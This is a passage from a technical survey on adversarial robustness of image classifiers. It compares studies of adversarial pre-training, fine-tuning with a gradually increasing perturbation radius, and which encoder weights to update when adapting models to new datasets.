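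A pre-trained encoder might supply some of the missing information. In the Gaussian example, a learner who already had a good estimate of $\theta^*$ would need very few examples. But the theorem is about the number of examples from the task itself, so it doesn't establish whether photographs of other things, or training without an attack, can replace them.

When a pre-trained model is more robust, the gain may come from the extra images, a better starting point, or more total training. Most comparisons change at least two of these at once.

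### Pre-training on additional images

Hendrycks and colleagues obtained the best-known early gain from pre-training. They adversarially pre-trained a wide residual network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The robust accuracies below are measured against PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
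|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training, then 5 epochs on all weights | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial pre-training, then the last layer only | – | 46.6% | – | 26.1% |

The gains are 11.6 and 9.2 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In the last row, a linear layer on top of features learned from ImageNet was slightly more robust than a whole network trained on the task. The benefit hardly depended on having seen the same objects in pre-training. After Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell by only 1.04 points.

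A stronger attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images, lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 57.4% to 52.9%. A bigger problem is that the baseline figures, 87.3% and 45.8%, are the same as those Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, before anyone had described robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% from random weights just by stopping training at the right time. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but most of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 could come from avoiding overfitting, which a five-epoch run does automatically.

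On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues' best figure was 28.1%, still well below 33.5%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and it makes sense that outside images would help more when a task has few of its own.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, tested the value of extra images more cleanly by changing only the pre-training data and keeping the fine-tuning fixed. They took two ResNet-50 models with ordinary pre-training, one on ImageNet alone and the other on ImageNet plus roughly a billion additional images, and adversarially fine-tuned both on ImageNet for 10 epochs. At 2/255, the model pre-trained on the additional images had higher robust accuracy (50.5% versus 43.0%) and higher clean accuracy (74.5% versus 69.5%).

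Smaller additions of pre-training data helped much less. When Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the ordinary pre-training for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. Chen and colleagues increased their adversarial pre-training set from 30,000 to 150,000 images and gained 0.97 points.

Singh and colleagues found no benefit from a larger pre-training set. They compared starting models pre-trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet with models first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The larger set changed robust accuracy by −0.4 to +0.2 points. One possible reason is that their adversarial training lasted 50 or 300 epochs, long enough to erase differences in the starting weights that would still matter after 10. ImageNet-21k is also a far smaller addition than a billion images.

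### Pre-training on the same images

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used only the CIFAR-10 training set for pre-training and fine-tuning. The three pre-training tasks did not use the labels. They trained the network to select the patch that fills a gap in an image, predict how far an image has been rotated, or predict the correct order of an image's shuffled pieces.

They considered three kinds of pre-training (none, ordinary and adversarial) and four kinds of fine-tuning, which could be ordinary or adversarial and could update all the weights or leave the pre-trained blocks frozen. They reported eight of the twelve combinations. These are the ones that used adversarial training somewhere, with ranges across the three pre-training tasks and robust accuracy measured by PGD-20 at 8/255:

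| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fine-tuning epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all weights | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, all weights | 85.2–86.7% | 50.4–51.0% | 45–60 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 84.5–86.0% | 49.6–51.1% | 46–50 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pre-trained blocks frozen | 72.8–82.3% | 32.6–45.1% | 47–64 |
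| Adversarial | Ordinary, pre-trained blocks frozen | 78.9–86.8% | 2.7–18.2% | 82–99 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all weights | 93.1–94.8% | 0.0% | 86–93 |

The largest gain over training from scratch was 3.83 points, with about half the epochs. Chen and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, and that adversarial pre-training mainly makes fine-tuning faster. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful because ordinary pre-training shortened fine-tuning about as much and gave slightly higher robust accuracy on average (50.8% against 50.4%). The kind of pre-training seems to matter more when the model moves to a different dataset, as *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found.

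Robust overfitting may have inflated this gain as well. Chen and colleagues picked each network's checkpoint by its clean accuracy. The checkpoint for the network trained from scratch came from epoch 99 of 100, by which time robust accuracy on test images has often started to fall. The pre-trained networks' checkpoints came from around the middle of the run.

The epoch counts also leave out the pre-training. The best result in the experiments, 54.64%, came from averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned networks, which together took 144 epochs of fine-tuning on top of three rounds of adversarial pre-training. Averaging three networks trained from scratch might also have helped, but the main results don't include that comparison.

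Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on full-size photographs. They trained each architecture on ImageNet for 50 epochs, with two attack steps at 4/255, once from random weights and once from the weights of an ordinary classifier already trained on the same images and labels. Their figures are the most reliable of the group because they measured robust accuracy with the full AutoAttack.

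| Architecture | Clean, random start | Clean, pre-trained start | Robust, random start | Robust, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 68.0% | 31.7% | 38.9% |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 62.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 44.3% |

Starting from pre-trained weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points across all six architectures tested, and clean accuracy rose as well. Extra data cannot explain these gains, and neither can the robustness of the starting models, since ordinary classifiers have practically none.

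Additional training could explain part of the advantage of starting from pre-trained weights. Singh and colleagues measure compute in passes through the network per training image, so 50 epochs with two attack steps come to 150 passes. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers of these types commonly train for about 300 epochs, or 300 passes. On that estimate, the pre-trained networks had 450 passes in total, three times as many as the networks trained from random weights, and there was no 450-pass run from random weights for comparison.

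Indirect evidence suggests that the extra passes do not fully explain the benefit of pre-training. Singh and colleagues later extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs, adding 750 passes. This raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.8 for ViT-S, while the pre-trained start had added 4.5 and 7.3. The gains from longer training were measured from a higher baseline, where further improvement is harder, so the comparison somewhat favours pre-training.

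Pre-trained weights also let Singh and colleagues train a ConvNeXt normally with heavy data augmentation, which distorts training images and blends pairs of them. The same training failed from random weights. In the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T, the augmentation added another 4.9 points of robust accuracy. It added almost nothing to ViT-S in a 50-epoch run.

They explain that a low loss on clean images helps a lot in the first stages of adversarial training. This fits the way Mądry and colleagues' small MNIST networks failed, by assigning every image to the same class. A network that can already tell the classes apart should be less likely to end up with that solution.

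### Less adversarial training

According to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), reliable robustness generally requires repeating adversarial training for every new task. In practice, starting from pre-trained weights is therefore often appealing because it reduces the training needed rather than because it improves accuracy.

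Jeddi and colleagues tried to show how much training this could save. They fine-tuned normally trained classifiers with 10 epochs of adversarial training. The learning rate started low to keep the network from abruptly losing what it had learned, rose over the first few epochs, and then fell quickly.

They chose to reduce the learning rate quickly after comparing six schedules, each of which halved the rate at a different interval. They used each schedule to fine-tune a ResNet-18 from the same starting weights. The longer the rate stayed constant between halvings, the more robust the network became on its training images and the less robust it became on test images.

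| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Full adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary model, 10 adversarial epochs | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Full adversarial training | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ordinary model, 10 adversarial epochs | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 min |
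| ImageNet, 2/255 | Full adversarial training | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ordinary model, 10 adversarial epochs | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

Jeddi and colleagues report that starting from a pre-trained model cuts training time by a factor of 8 to 10, which is right for someone who already has the ordinary model. For CIFAR-100, they list about 750 minutes for ordinary training, and including that time reduces the saving to a factor of about four.

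The apparent gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the baseline is again the 2017 result, and 51.7% is about five points below Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network. On ImageNet, the short run lost two points of robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues also tested only with PGD-20, and AutoAttack would probably lower all these figures. Short fine-tuning seems to achieve most of the robustness of a full run with less compute, but not to exceed it.

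A fairer test of the starting point would keep the images and the total length of training the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, came close by fixing the total number of epochs. They started from random weights, trained on clean images for the first part of the run, then switched to adversarial training on the same images. They report that this gave equal or better robustness and higher clean accuracy than adversarial training throughout, with 8 to 25% less computation.

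The saving is about as large as expected. By the earlier count, an ordinary training step takes 3 units of computation and a PGD-10 step takes 23, so replacing a fifth of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones saves about 17%. Robustness didn't suffer, even though the network was trained on fewer adversarial examples. Neither extra data nor extra training can account for that, which leaves the starting weights as the explanation.

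Wang and colleagues' theoretical account is weaker than their experiment. They suggest that ordinary training may produce an encoder whose embedding changes less when the input changes, which would tighten a bound on the adversarial error. But ordinary classifiers have near-zero robust accuracy, which is evidence against this. Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that fits both sets of results: adversarial training goes better once the network can already classify clean images.

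## Whether the starting model must already be robust

Nearly all downloaded encoders have had only ordinary pre-training. Singh and colleagues showed on ImageNet that this need not matter much when the fine-tuning dataset is large. Most fine-tuning tasks have far fewer images, and researchers disagree about whether adversarial fine-tuning can work on them without adversarial pre-training.

### The case for adversarial pre-training

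In *TWINS* (2023), Liu and colleagues proposed a way to fine-tune adversarially pre-trained models. They considered adversarial pre-training indispensable and did not apply their method to ordinary models. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) disputed that adversarial pre-training is indispensable.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (*AutoLoRa*, 2023) varied the attack radius during pre-training, down to zero (ordinary pre-training). They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with an attack radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and on DTD, a texture dataset with 2,760 training images. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 for a TRADES-like loss and for AutoLoRa, which handles clean images in a small added branch.

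| Pre-training radius | CIFAR-100, TRADES-like | CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | DTD, TRADES-like | DTD, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 27.2% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 1/255 | 26.3% | 30.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.1% | 32.7% | 23.5% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 31.4% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 27.6% |

Pre-training with a radius of 1/255 brought most of the benefit, even though the test radius was 8/255. On CIFAR-100, changing the fine-tuning method also doubled the ordinary model's robust accuracy, so its weights were a worse starting point but still usable. On DTD, its robust accuracy stayed low with both methods. Xu and colleagues conclude only that a larger pre-training radius is beneficial, and these figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

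The broadest comparison is in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, where Hua, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary, CLIP and adversarially pre-trained models at 8/255. These are their results for a vision transformer under PGD-10:

| Starting model | Weights updated | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Caltech256 clean | Caltech256 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | All | 87.9% | 50.5% | 52.8% | 25.9% |
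| CLIP | All | 78.5% | 45.3% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | All | 89.3% | 51.6% | 71.0% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | Head only | 53.0% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| CLIP | Head only | 74.9% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | Head only | 84.4% | 35.8% | 79.4% | 48.2% |

With full fine-tuning, adversarial pre-training added about one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost eleven on Caltech256. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the version of Caltech256 used had 57. The architecture also matters, because the gain on CIFAR-10 was 7.3 points with a Swin transformer.

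When only the head is trainable, there is a very strong case that the starting model must already be robust, because retraining the head won't help if an attacker can move the embedding almost anywhere.

Methods that update a small share of the encoder's weights also did badly when they started from ordinary weights, but not always for the same reason. LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to some of the weight matrices, reached 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on Caltech256. Its clean accuracy on Caltech256 was only 1.0%. That network had not learned to recognise the objects, so its low robust accuracy doesn't show that LoRA can't make an ordinary encoder robust.

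Hua and colleagues concluded from CLIP's results that a larger pre-training dataset cannot replace adversarial pre-training. They also observed that full fine-tuning was the best of their six methods for an ordinary model, and recommended it when no robust model is available. Their claim that the starting model must be robust therefore applies mostly to methods that freeze all or nearly all of the encoder.

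### Delayed learning

Ngnawé and colleagues studied how training proceeds when an ordinary encoder is trained against attacks of a fixed radius from the first epoch. They used six ordinary models, two of them CLIP encoders, and five datasets: Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars, CUB (bird species) and FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft variants). Every run updated all the weights for 50 epochs. The attack was AutoAttack's APGD, with 7 steps in training and 10 in testing.

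In a first experiment with two transformers, adversarial fine-tuning with a radius of even 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and in the worst cases the models ended below 5% clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer. It was mildest on Caltech256, whose classes look very different, and most severe on Aircraft, whose classes look very similar.

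Ordinary fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed radius of 4/255, accuracy stayed near chance until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The Swin model's final clean accuracy at this radius fell in the same order, from 80.0% on Caltech256 to 60.2% on Cars and 7.7% on Aircraft.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay as the number of epochs before validation accuracy passed 5%, and found that its correlation with the final loss of accuracy was above 90%. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a run that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. A hard task could also cause both the delay and the poor result. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause of the lost accuracy.

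If lost time is a large part of the problem, that would help explain why Singh and colleagues had no such trouble on ImageNet. Fifty epochs of training cover 64 million images on ImageNet, counting repeats, but only about 300,000 on CUB, which has 5,994 training images. A delay that uses up most of a run on CUB would be negligible on ImageNet. Running the fixed-radius training for longer on the small datasets would test this explanation.

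### Why the clean and adversarial losses conflict

Ngnawé and colleagues' explanation is that, near ordinary pre-trained weights, the step that lowers the clean loss tends to raise the adversarial loss. The earlier classifier with 10,000 weak hints shows how this can happen. Each input value equals $0.02y$ plus noise. Suppose the classifier gives every value the same weight $a$, which starts at zero.

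The average clean margin is $200a$. An attacker who can move each value by 0.04 reduces it by $400a$, to $-200a$. Increasing $a$ therefore lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and adversarial training keeps $a$ at zero.

At a radius of 0.01, the attacker reduces the margin by only $100a$, leaving $100a$, so both losses fall as $a$ grows. The conflict between the two losses therefore depends on the radius, which suggests starting with a small one. A real encoder would still have to learn more robust features before the radius became large.

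The conference version of *AutoLoRa* (2024) measures the conflict directly, using the cosine between the gradients of the clean loss and the TRADES divergence term with respect to the encoder's weights. During fine-tuning on DTD, the cosine stayed between roughly −0.55 and −0.30. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.4, a small gradient step on one loss that lowers it by 1 unit raises the other by 0.4.

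That measurement is imperfect evidence about ordinary models because its encoder had been adversarially pre-trained. The divergence term is also smallest when a network gives the same output for every image, so it inherently conflicts to some extent with the clean loss. Ngnawé and colleagues instead trained with cross-entropy on perturbed images, a loss that rewards correct answers.

Their own evidence comes from loss curves for the Swin model on Cars. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss while the adversarial loss rose. With a fixed radius of 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly fell during the first 20 epochs and the clean loss was almost equal to it, as would happen if the network nearly ignored the image.

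*LORE* (2025) reports a related problem in image encoders, where adversarial fine-tuning quickly moved the embeddings of clean images away from those of the original encoder and training was unstable early on.

### Raising the radius gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to change the radius during training. Their method, Epsilon-Scheduling, sets the radius at epoch $t$ to

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

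They used $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ throughout. With a target of 4/255, the radius rises by 0.16/255 per epoch between those points:

| Epoch | Calculation | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | – | 0 |
| 20 | 8/25 × 4/255 | 1.28/255 |
| 30 | 18/25 × 4/255 | 2.88/255 |
| 37 to 49 | – | 4/255 |

They took both values from the worst case in their first experiment, the Swin model on Aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay with a fixed radius was about 37 epochs. By the earlier count, skipping the attack while the schedule keeps the radius at zero would also cut total computation by about a fifth.

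The improvement was largest for the CLIP models. On Cars at 4/255, CLIP's vision transformer went from 4.9% clean and 3.0% robust accuracy with a fixed radius to 86.7% and 58.6% with the schedule. Averages over the five datasets at 4/255 were:

| Ordinary starting model | Clean, fixed | Clean, schedule | Robust, fixed | Robust, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3% | 71.0% | 16.9% | 22.7% |
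| Swin | 56.4% | 79.8% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1% | 84.1% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 67.8% | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7% | 73.8% | 5.7% | 39.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1% | 80.7% | 14.4% | 49.1% |

These results undercut Hua and colleagues' conclusion about CLIP. CLIP's transformer was the worst of the six starting models when the radius was fixed, but with the schedule it was more robust than the ordinary ImageNet transformer on all five datasets. CLIP's weights were therefore useful, but fixed-radius training did not take advantage of them.

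The comparison also somewhat favors fixed-radius training, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for clean accuracy on the fixed-radius runs and reused those values for the scheduled runs. They ran the full AutoAttack only on the Swin model for Cars and Aircraft, where it lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by about one point or less.

A fixed radius still gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 settings at 4/255. Four were on Dogs, three on Caltech256 and two on CUB, and none involved a CLIP model. In these nine settings, the schedule lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 5.3 points compared with the fixed radius, but raised clean accuracy by 5 to 14 points. The fixed-radius model had learned the task reasonably well in all nine, with a clean accuracy of at least 56%.

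At 8/255 the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in at least 27 of the 30 settings. Average robust accuracy was still low, ranging from 10.5% for ResNet-50 to 32.2% for CLIP ConvNeXt.

### Why the order matters

Smaller average perturbations alone do not explain why the schedule works. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a random radius between zero and the target for each epoch. Over 50 epochs, the random radii and the schedule both average half the target. On Cars at 4/255, CLIP ConvNeXt reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy with the schedule, but 8.1% and 3.9% with random radii. The order of the radii matters, since a random draw can put large ones near the start.

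The increase also has to be gradual. These results are for the Swin model on Cars at 4/255:

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed radius) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt switch) | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 12 | 12 (abrupt switch) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 25 (abrupt switch) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
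| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Raising the perturbation radius from zero to its full value in one step at epoch 12 destroyed what the model had learned, and the model never recovered. Presumably it depended on fragile features by then, so the first full-strength attacks produced very large losses. Switching after only five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning did much less damage.

An abrupt switch doesn't always fail. Wang and colleagues used one successfully when training from random weights, and Jeddi and colleagues went directly from ordinary weights to adversarial training, though with a low initial learning rate. The failure on Cars may depend on the learning rate at the switch, which Ngnawé and colleagues did not vary separately.

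Increasing the radius from epoch 5 to epoch 25, which left more epochs at the full radius than the default schedule did, raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. A shorter phase of ordinary training is therefore worth trying if robust accuracy matters most.

### Expected robustness

To compare models that differ in both clean and robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced a measure they call expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target:

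$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \mathrm{Acc}_r\,dr.$$

In practice they measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Writing $A_i$ for accuracy at $i/255$, the estimate for a target of 4/255 is

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(\tfrac12 A_0 + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \tfrac12 A_4\Big).$$

The schedule had higher expected robustness in all 30 settings at both targets, including those where its robust accuracy was lower. For example, with ConvNeXt on Dogs, it lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3% but raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%.

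They justify the measure by arguing that real inputs may or may not be perturbed, and that users can replace the uniform average with one that suits their application. But an attacker who can use 4/255 has no reason to settle for 1/255, since the larger ball contains every smaller perturbation. Only $A_4$ matters against that attacker, and its weight in the average is just one eighth.

Two invented models show how much the average can hide:

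| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 53.75% |
| B | 60% | 57% | 54% | 50% | 48% | 53.75% |

Model A offers no protection at the target radius, while model B withstands the attack on almost half of inputs. Expected robustness summarizes the whole accuracy curve, but it can't replace robust accuracy at the radius of the attacks a system must withstand.

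### How much a robust start still adds

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned adversarially pre-trained models on three of their datasets. The table compares the robust accuracy of these models at 4/255 with that of ordinary and CLIP models from the same architecture family. The ordinary and CLIP models were fine-tuned with the schedule, and the adversarially pre-trained ones with a fixed radius.

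| Architecture | Pre-training | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Ordinary, ImageNet | 13.2% | 41.7% | 19.1% |
| ViT | CLIP | 33.9% | 46.6% | 58.6% |
| ViT | Adversarial, ImageNet | 43.3% | 57.7% | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary, ImageNet | 38.0% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP | 50.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial, ImageNet | 62.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |

The adversarially pre-trained models had higher robust accuracy than the ordinary ImageNet models in every comparison, by 6 to 30 points. The ordinary ConvNeXt fell short even though it had also been pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-22k. The schedule did, however, close its gap in clean accuracy. It reached 78.4%, 89.4% and 88.9% on the three datasets, compared with 78.3%, 85.2% and 86.1% for the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt.

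On Cars, both CLIP models were more robust than the adversarially pre-trained models, which is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial pre-training is indispensable. CLIP had no such advantage on Aircraft or Caltech256, and its advantage on Cars may come from the captioned car photographs in its very large training set.

The schedule is usually a poor choice for a model that is already robust. With the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt on Aircraft, it raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points. This loss fits Chen and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights erases robustness, since the schedule begins with 12 epochs of such fine-tuning. On Caltech256, however, the same model gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

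A robust starting model has been proved necessary in one setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. In that setting, ordinary pre-training can't reach optimal robustness even with unlimited pre-training tasks and examples, while adversarial pre-training can. The theorem concerns a very simple type of model and data, but it agrees with Hua and colleagues' results for frozen encoders.

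Adversarial pre-training therefore seems necessary in practice when the encoder's weights stay fixed. When all the weights can change, it helps greatly on small datasets but is not required. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether a gradual schedule would also work for LoRA and similar methods.

Even the remaining advantage of robust starting models comes partly from additional adversarial training, since they had already trained against attacks on ImageNet before the new task. Someone with an ordinary encoder could do the same by first running a short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, as Jeddi and colleagues did, and then training on the small dataset with a fixed radius. None of these studies compares that approach with a scheduled run using the same total compute.

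## Choosing which weights to update

Fine-tuning does not have to change the whole encoder. Someone who adapts one encoder to fifty tasks may prefer to store fifty small sets of changes instead of fifty complete copies. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning makes this possible by training only a few per cent of the weights, or fewer. With $\theta_f$ for the frozen weights and $\theta_t$ for the trainable ones, the objective in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* becomes

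$$\min_{\theta_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_f,\theta_t,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Only the outer minimisation has changed. The attack still passes through the whole network, which is why freezing weights saves so little time.

### Why a new head cannot repair a fragile encoder

Suppose an attacker can perturb a cat photograph so that its embedding is identical to that of an unperturbed dog photograph. Any head, linear or not, then receives the same input for both photographs and must give the same output, so adversarial training of the head cannot separate them.

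Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, give a more general condition for linear heads. Let $g(x)$ be the embedding, $W_i$ the head's weights for class $i$, and $f_i(x)=W_i\,g(x)$ the score. A correct prediction $y$ survives every allowed perturbation if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

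for all of them. The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest class boundary. Doubling all the head's weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so a head gains no safety by being more confident. It can only place the boundaries differently. The left-hand side depends on the encoder alone.

The condition is stricter than necessary, because an embedding can also move parallel to a boundary without changing the prediction. With an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and a new head for CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of test images met the condition. All of those images withstood the attack, as did many others, and robust accuracy was 42.2%.

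In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained new heads on clean images and tested them with PGD-20. With frozen, ordinarily trained encoders, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%. With frozen, adversarially trained encoders, it ranged from 11.6% to 25.2%, at radii of 5/255 or 8/255. They also retrained robust CIFAR networks on clean images, starting with the blocks nearest the output and including progressively more of the 17 blocks. Robustness held when only the last blocks were retrained, but dropped suddenly when earlier ones were included, so most of it came from the features those last blocks received.

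An encoder that is robust on one kind of image may not be robust on another. Nern and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the embeddings of an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet. The average distance was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on a set of scenery photographs, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes. New heads for the last three datasets had clean accuracies of 87 to 92%, but their robust accuracies were 85.3%, 16% and 0%, respectively. The measurement needs no labels, so it is an easy check to run before deciding to keep the encoder frozen.

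### Six ways to fine-tune

Hua and colleagues compared six choices of trainable weights. Full fine-tuning and linear probing are the extremes. Between them:

- Adapters are small two-layer networks inserted into each layer of the transformer.
- LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 16, these hold 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.
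- Bias-only tuning trains the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.
- Visual prompts are extra trainable vectors, ten per layer here, that the transformer processes alongside the image patches.

All of them also train the head. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 for a vision transformer already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The shares of trainable weights are estimates that exclude the head.

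| Method | Trainable share | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Caltech256 | Average clean | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 51.6% | 36.7% | 80.17% | 44.15% |
| Adapters | 2% | 52.6% | 46.5% | 83.14% | 49.57% |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 56.3% | 45.2% | 82.63% | 50.72% |
| Bias only | 0.1% | 52.9% | 47.2% | 82.69% | 50.07% |
| Visual prompts | 0.1% | 54.3% | 46.8% | 82.09% | 50.52% |
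| Linear probing | 0% | 35.8% | 48.2% | 81.89% | 42.02% |

The four intermediate methods scored too closely to rank, but all of them beat full fine-tuning by more than five points. Full fine-tuning did better than they did when training started from an ordinary encoder. Freezing weights preserves what the encoder has already learned, so it helps if the encoder is robust and hurts otherwise.

Linear probing was the worst method on CIFAR-10 and the best on Caltech256. Most of its robustness comes from the pre-trained model. With a robust Swin transformer on Caltech256, a head trained on clean images already had 47.1% robust accuracy, and adversarial training of the head raised this to 54.5%. Full fine-tuning gave 0.2% robust accuracy with clean images and 49.1% with adversarial training, so the model had to relearn nearly all its robustness.

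A frozen encoder is also limited by its pre-training. The Swin transformer was pre-trained against attacks of radius 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing was more accurate than adapters under AutoAttack at that radius (73.5% vs. 68.5%), but less accurate at 8/255 (30.9% vs. 36.3%).

Hua and colleagues suggest predicting when linear probing will do well by comparing it with full fine-tuning in ordinary training. If the frozen features are good enough for clean images of the new task, their robustness tends to carry over too. The correlation across five datasets was 0.896, but each run appears in several of the comparisons, so there are fewer independent observations than data points.

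Freezing the pre-trained weights also tends to work better when the dataset is small. When Shafahi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 down to very few images per class, training a head on clean images over a frozen robust encoder gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. With more images per class, the adversarially fine-tuned network was more robust.

### How a random head damages the encoder

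Full fine-tuning normally starts with a randomly initialized head, which predicts poorly however good the encoder's embedding is. Training reduces the error by updating the head and the encoder together, so it also changes an encoder that didn't need correcting. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

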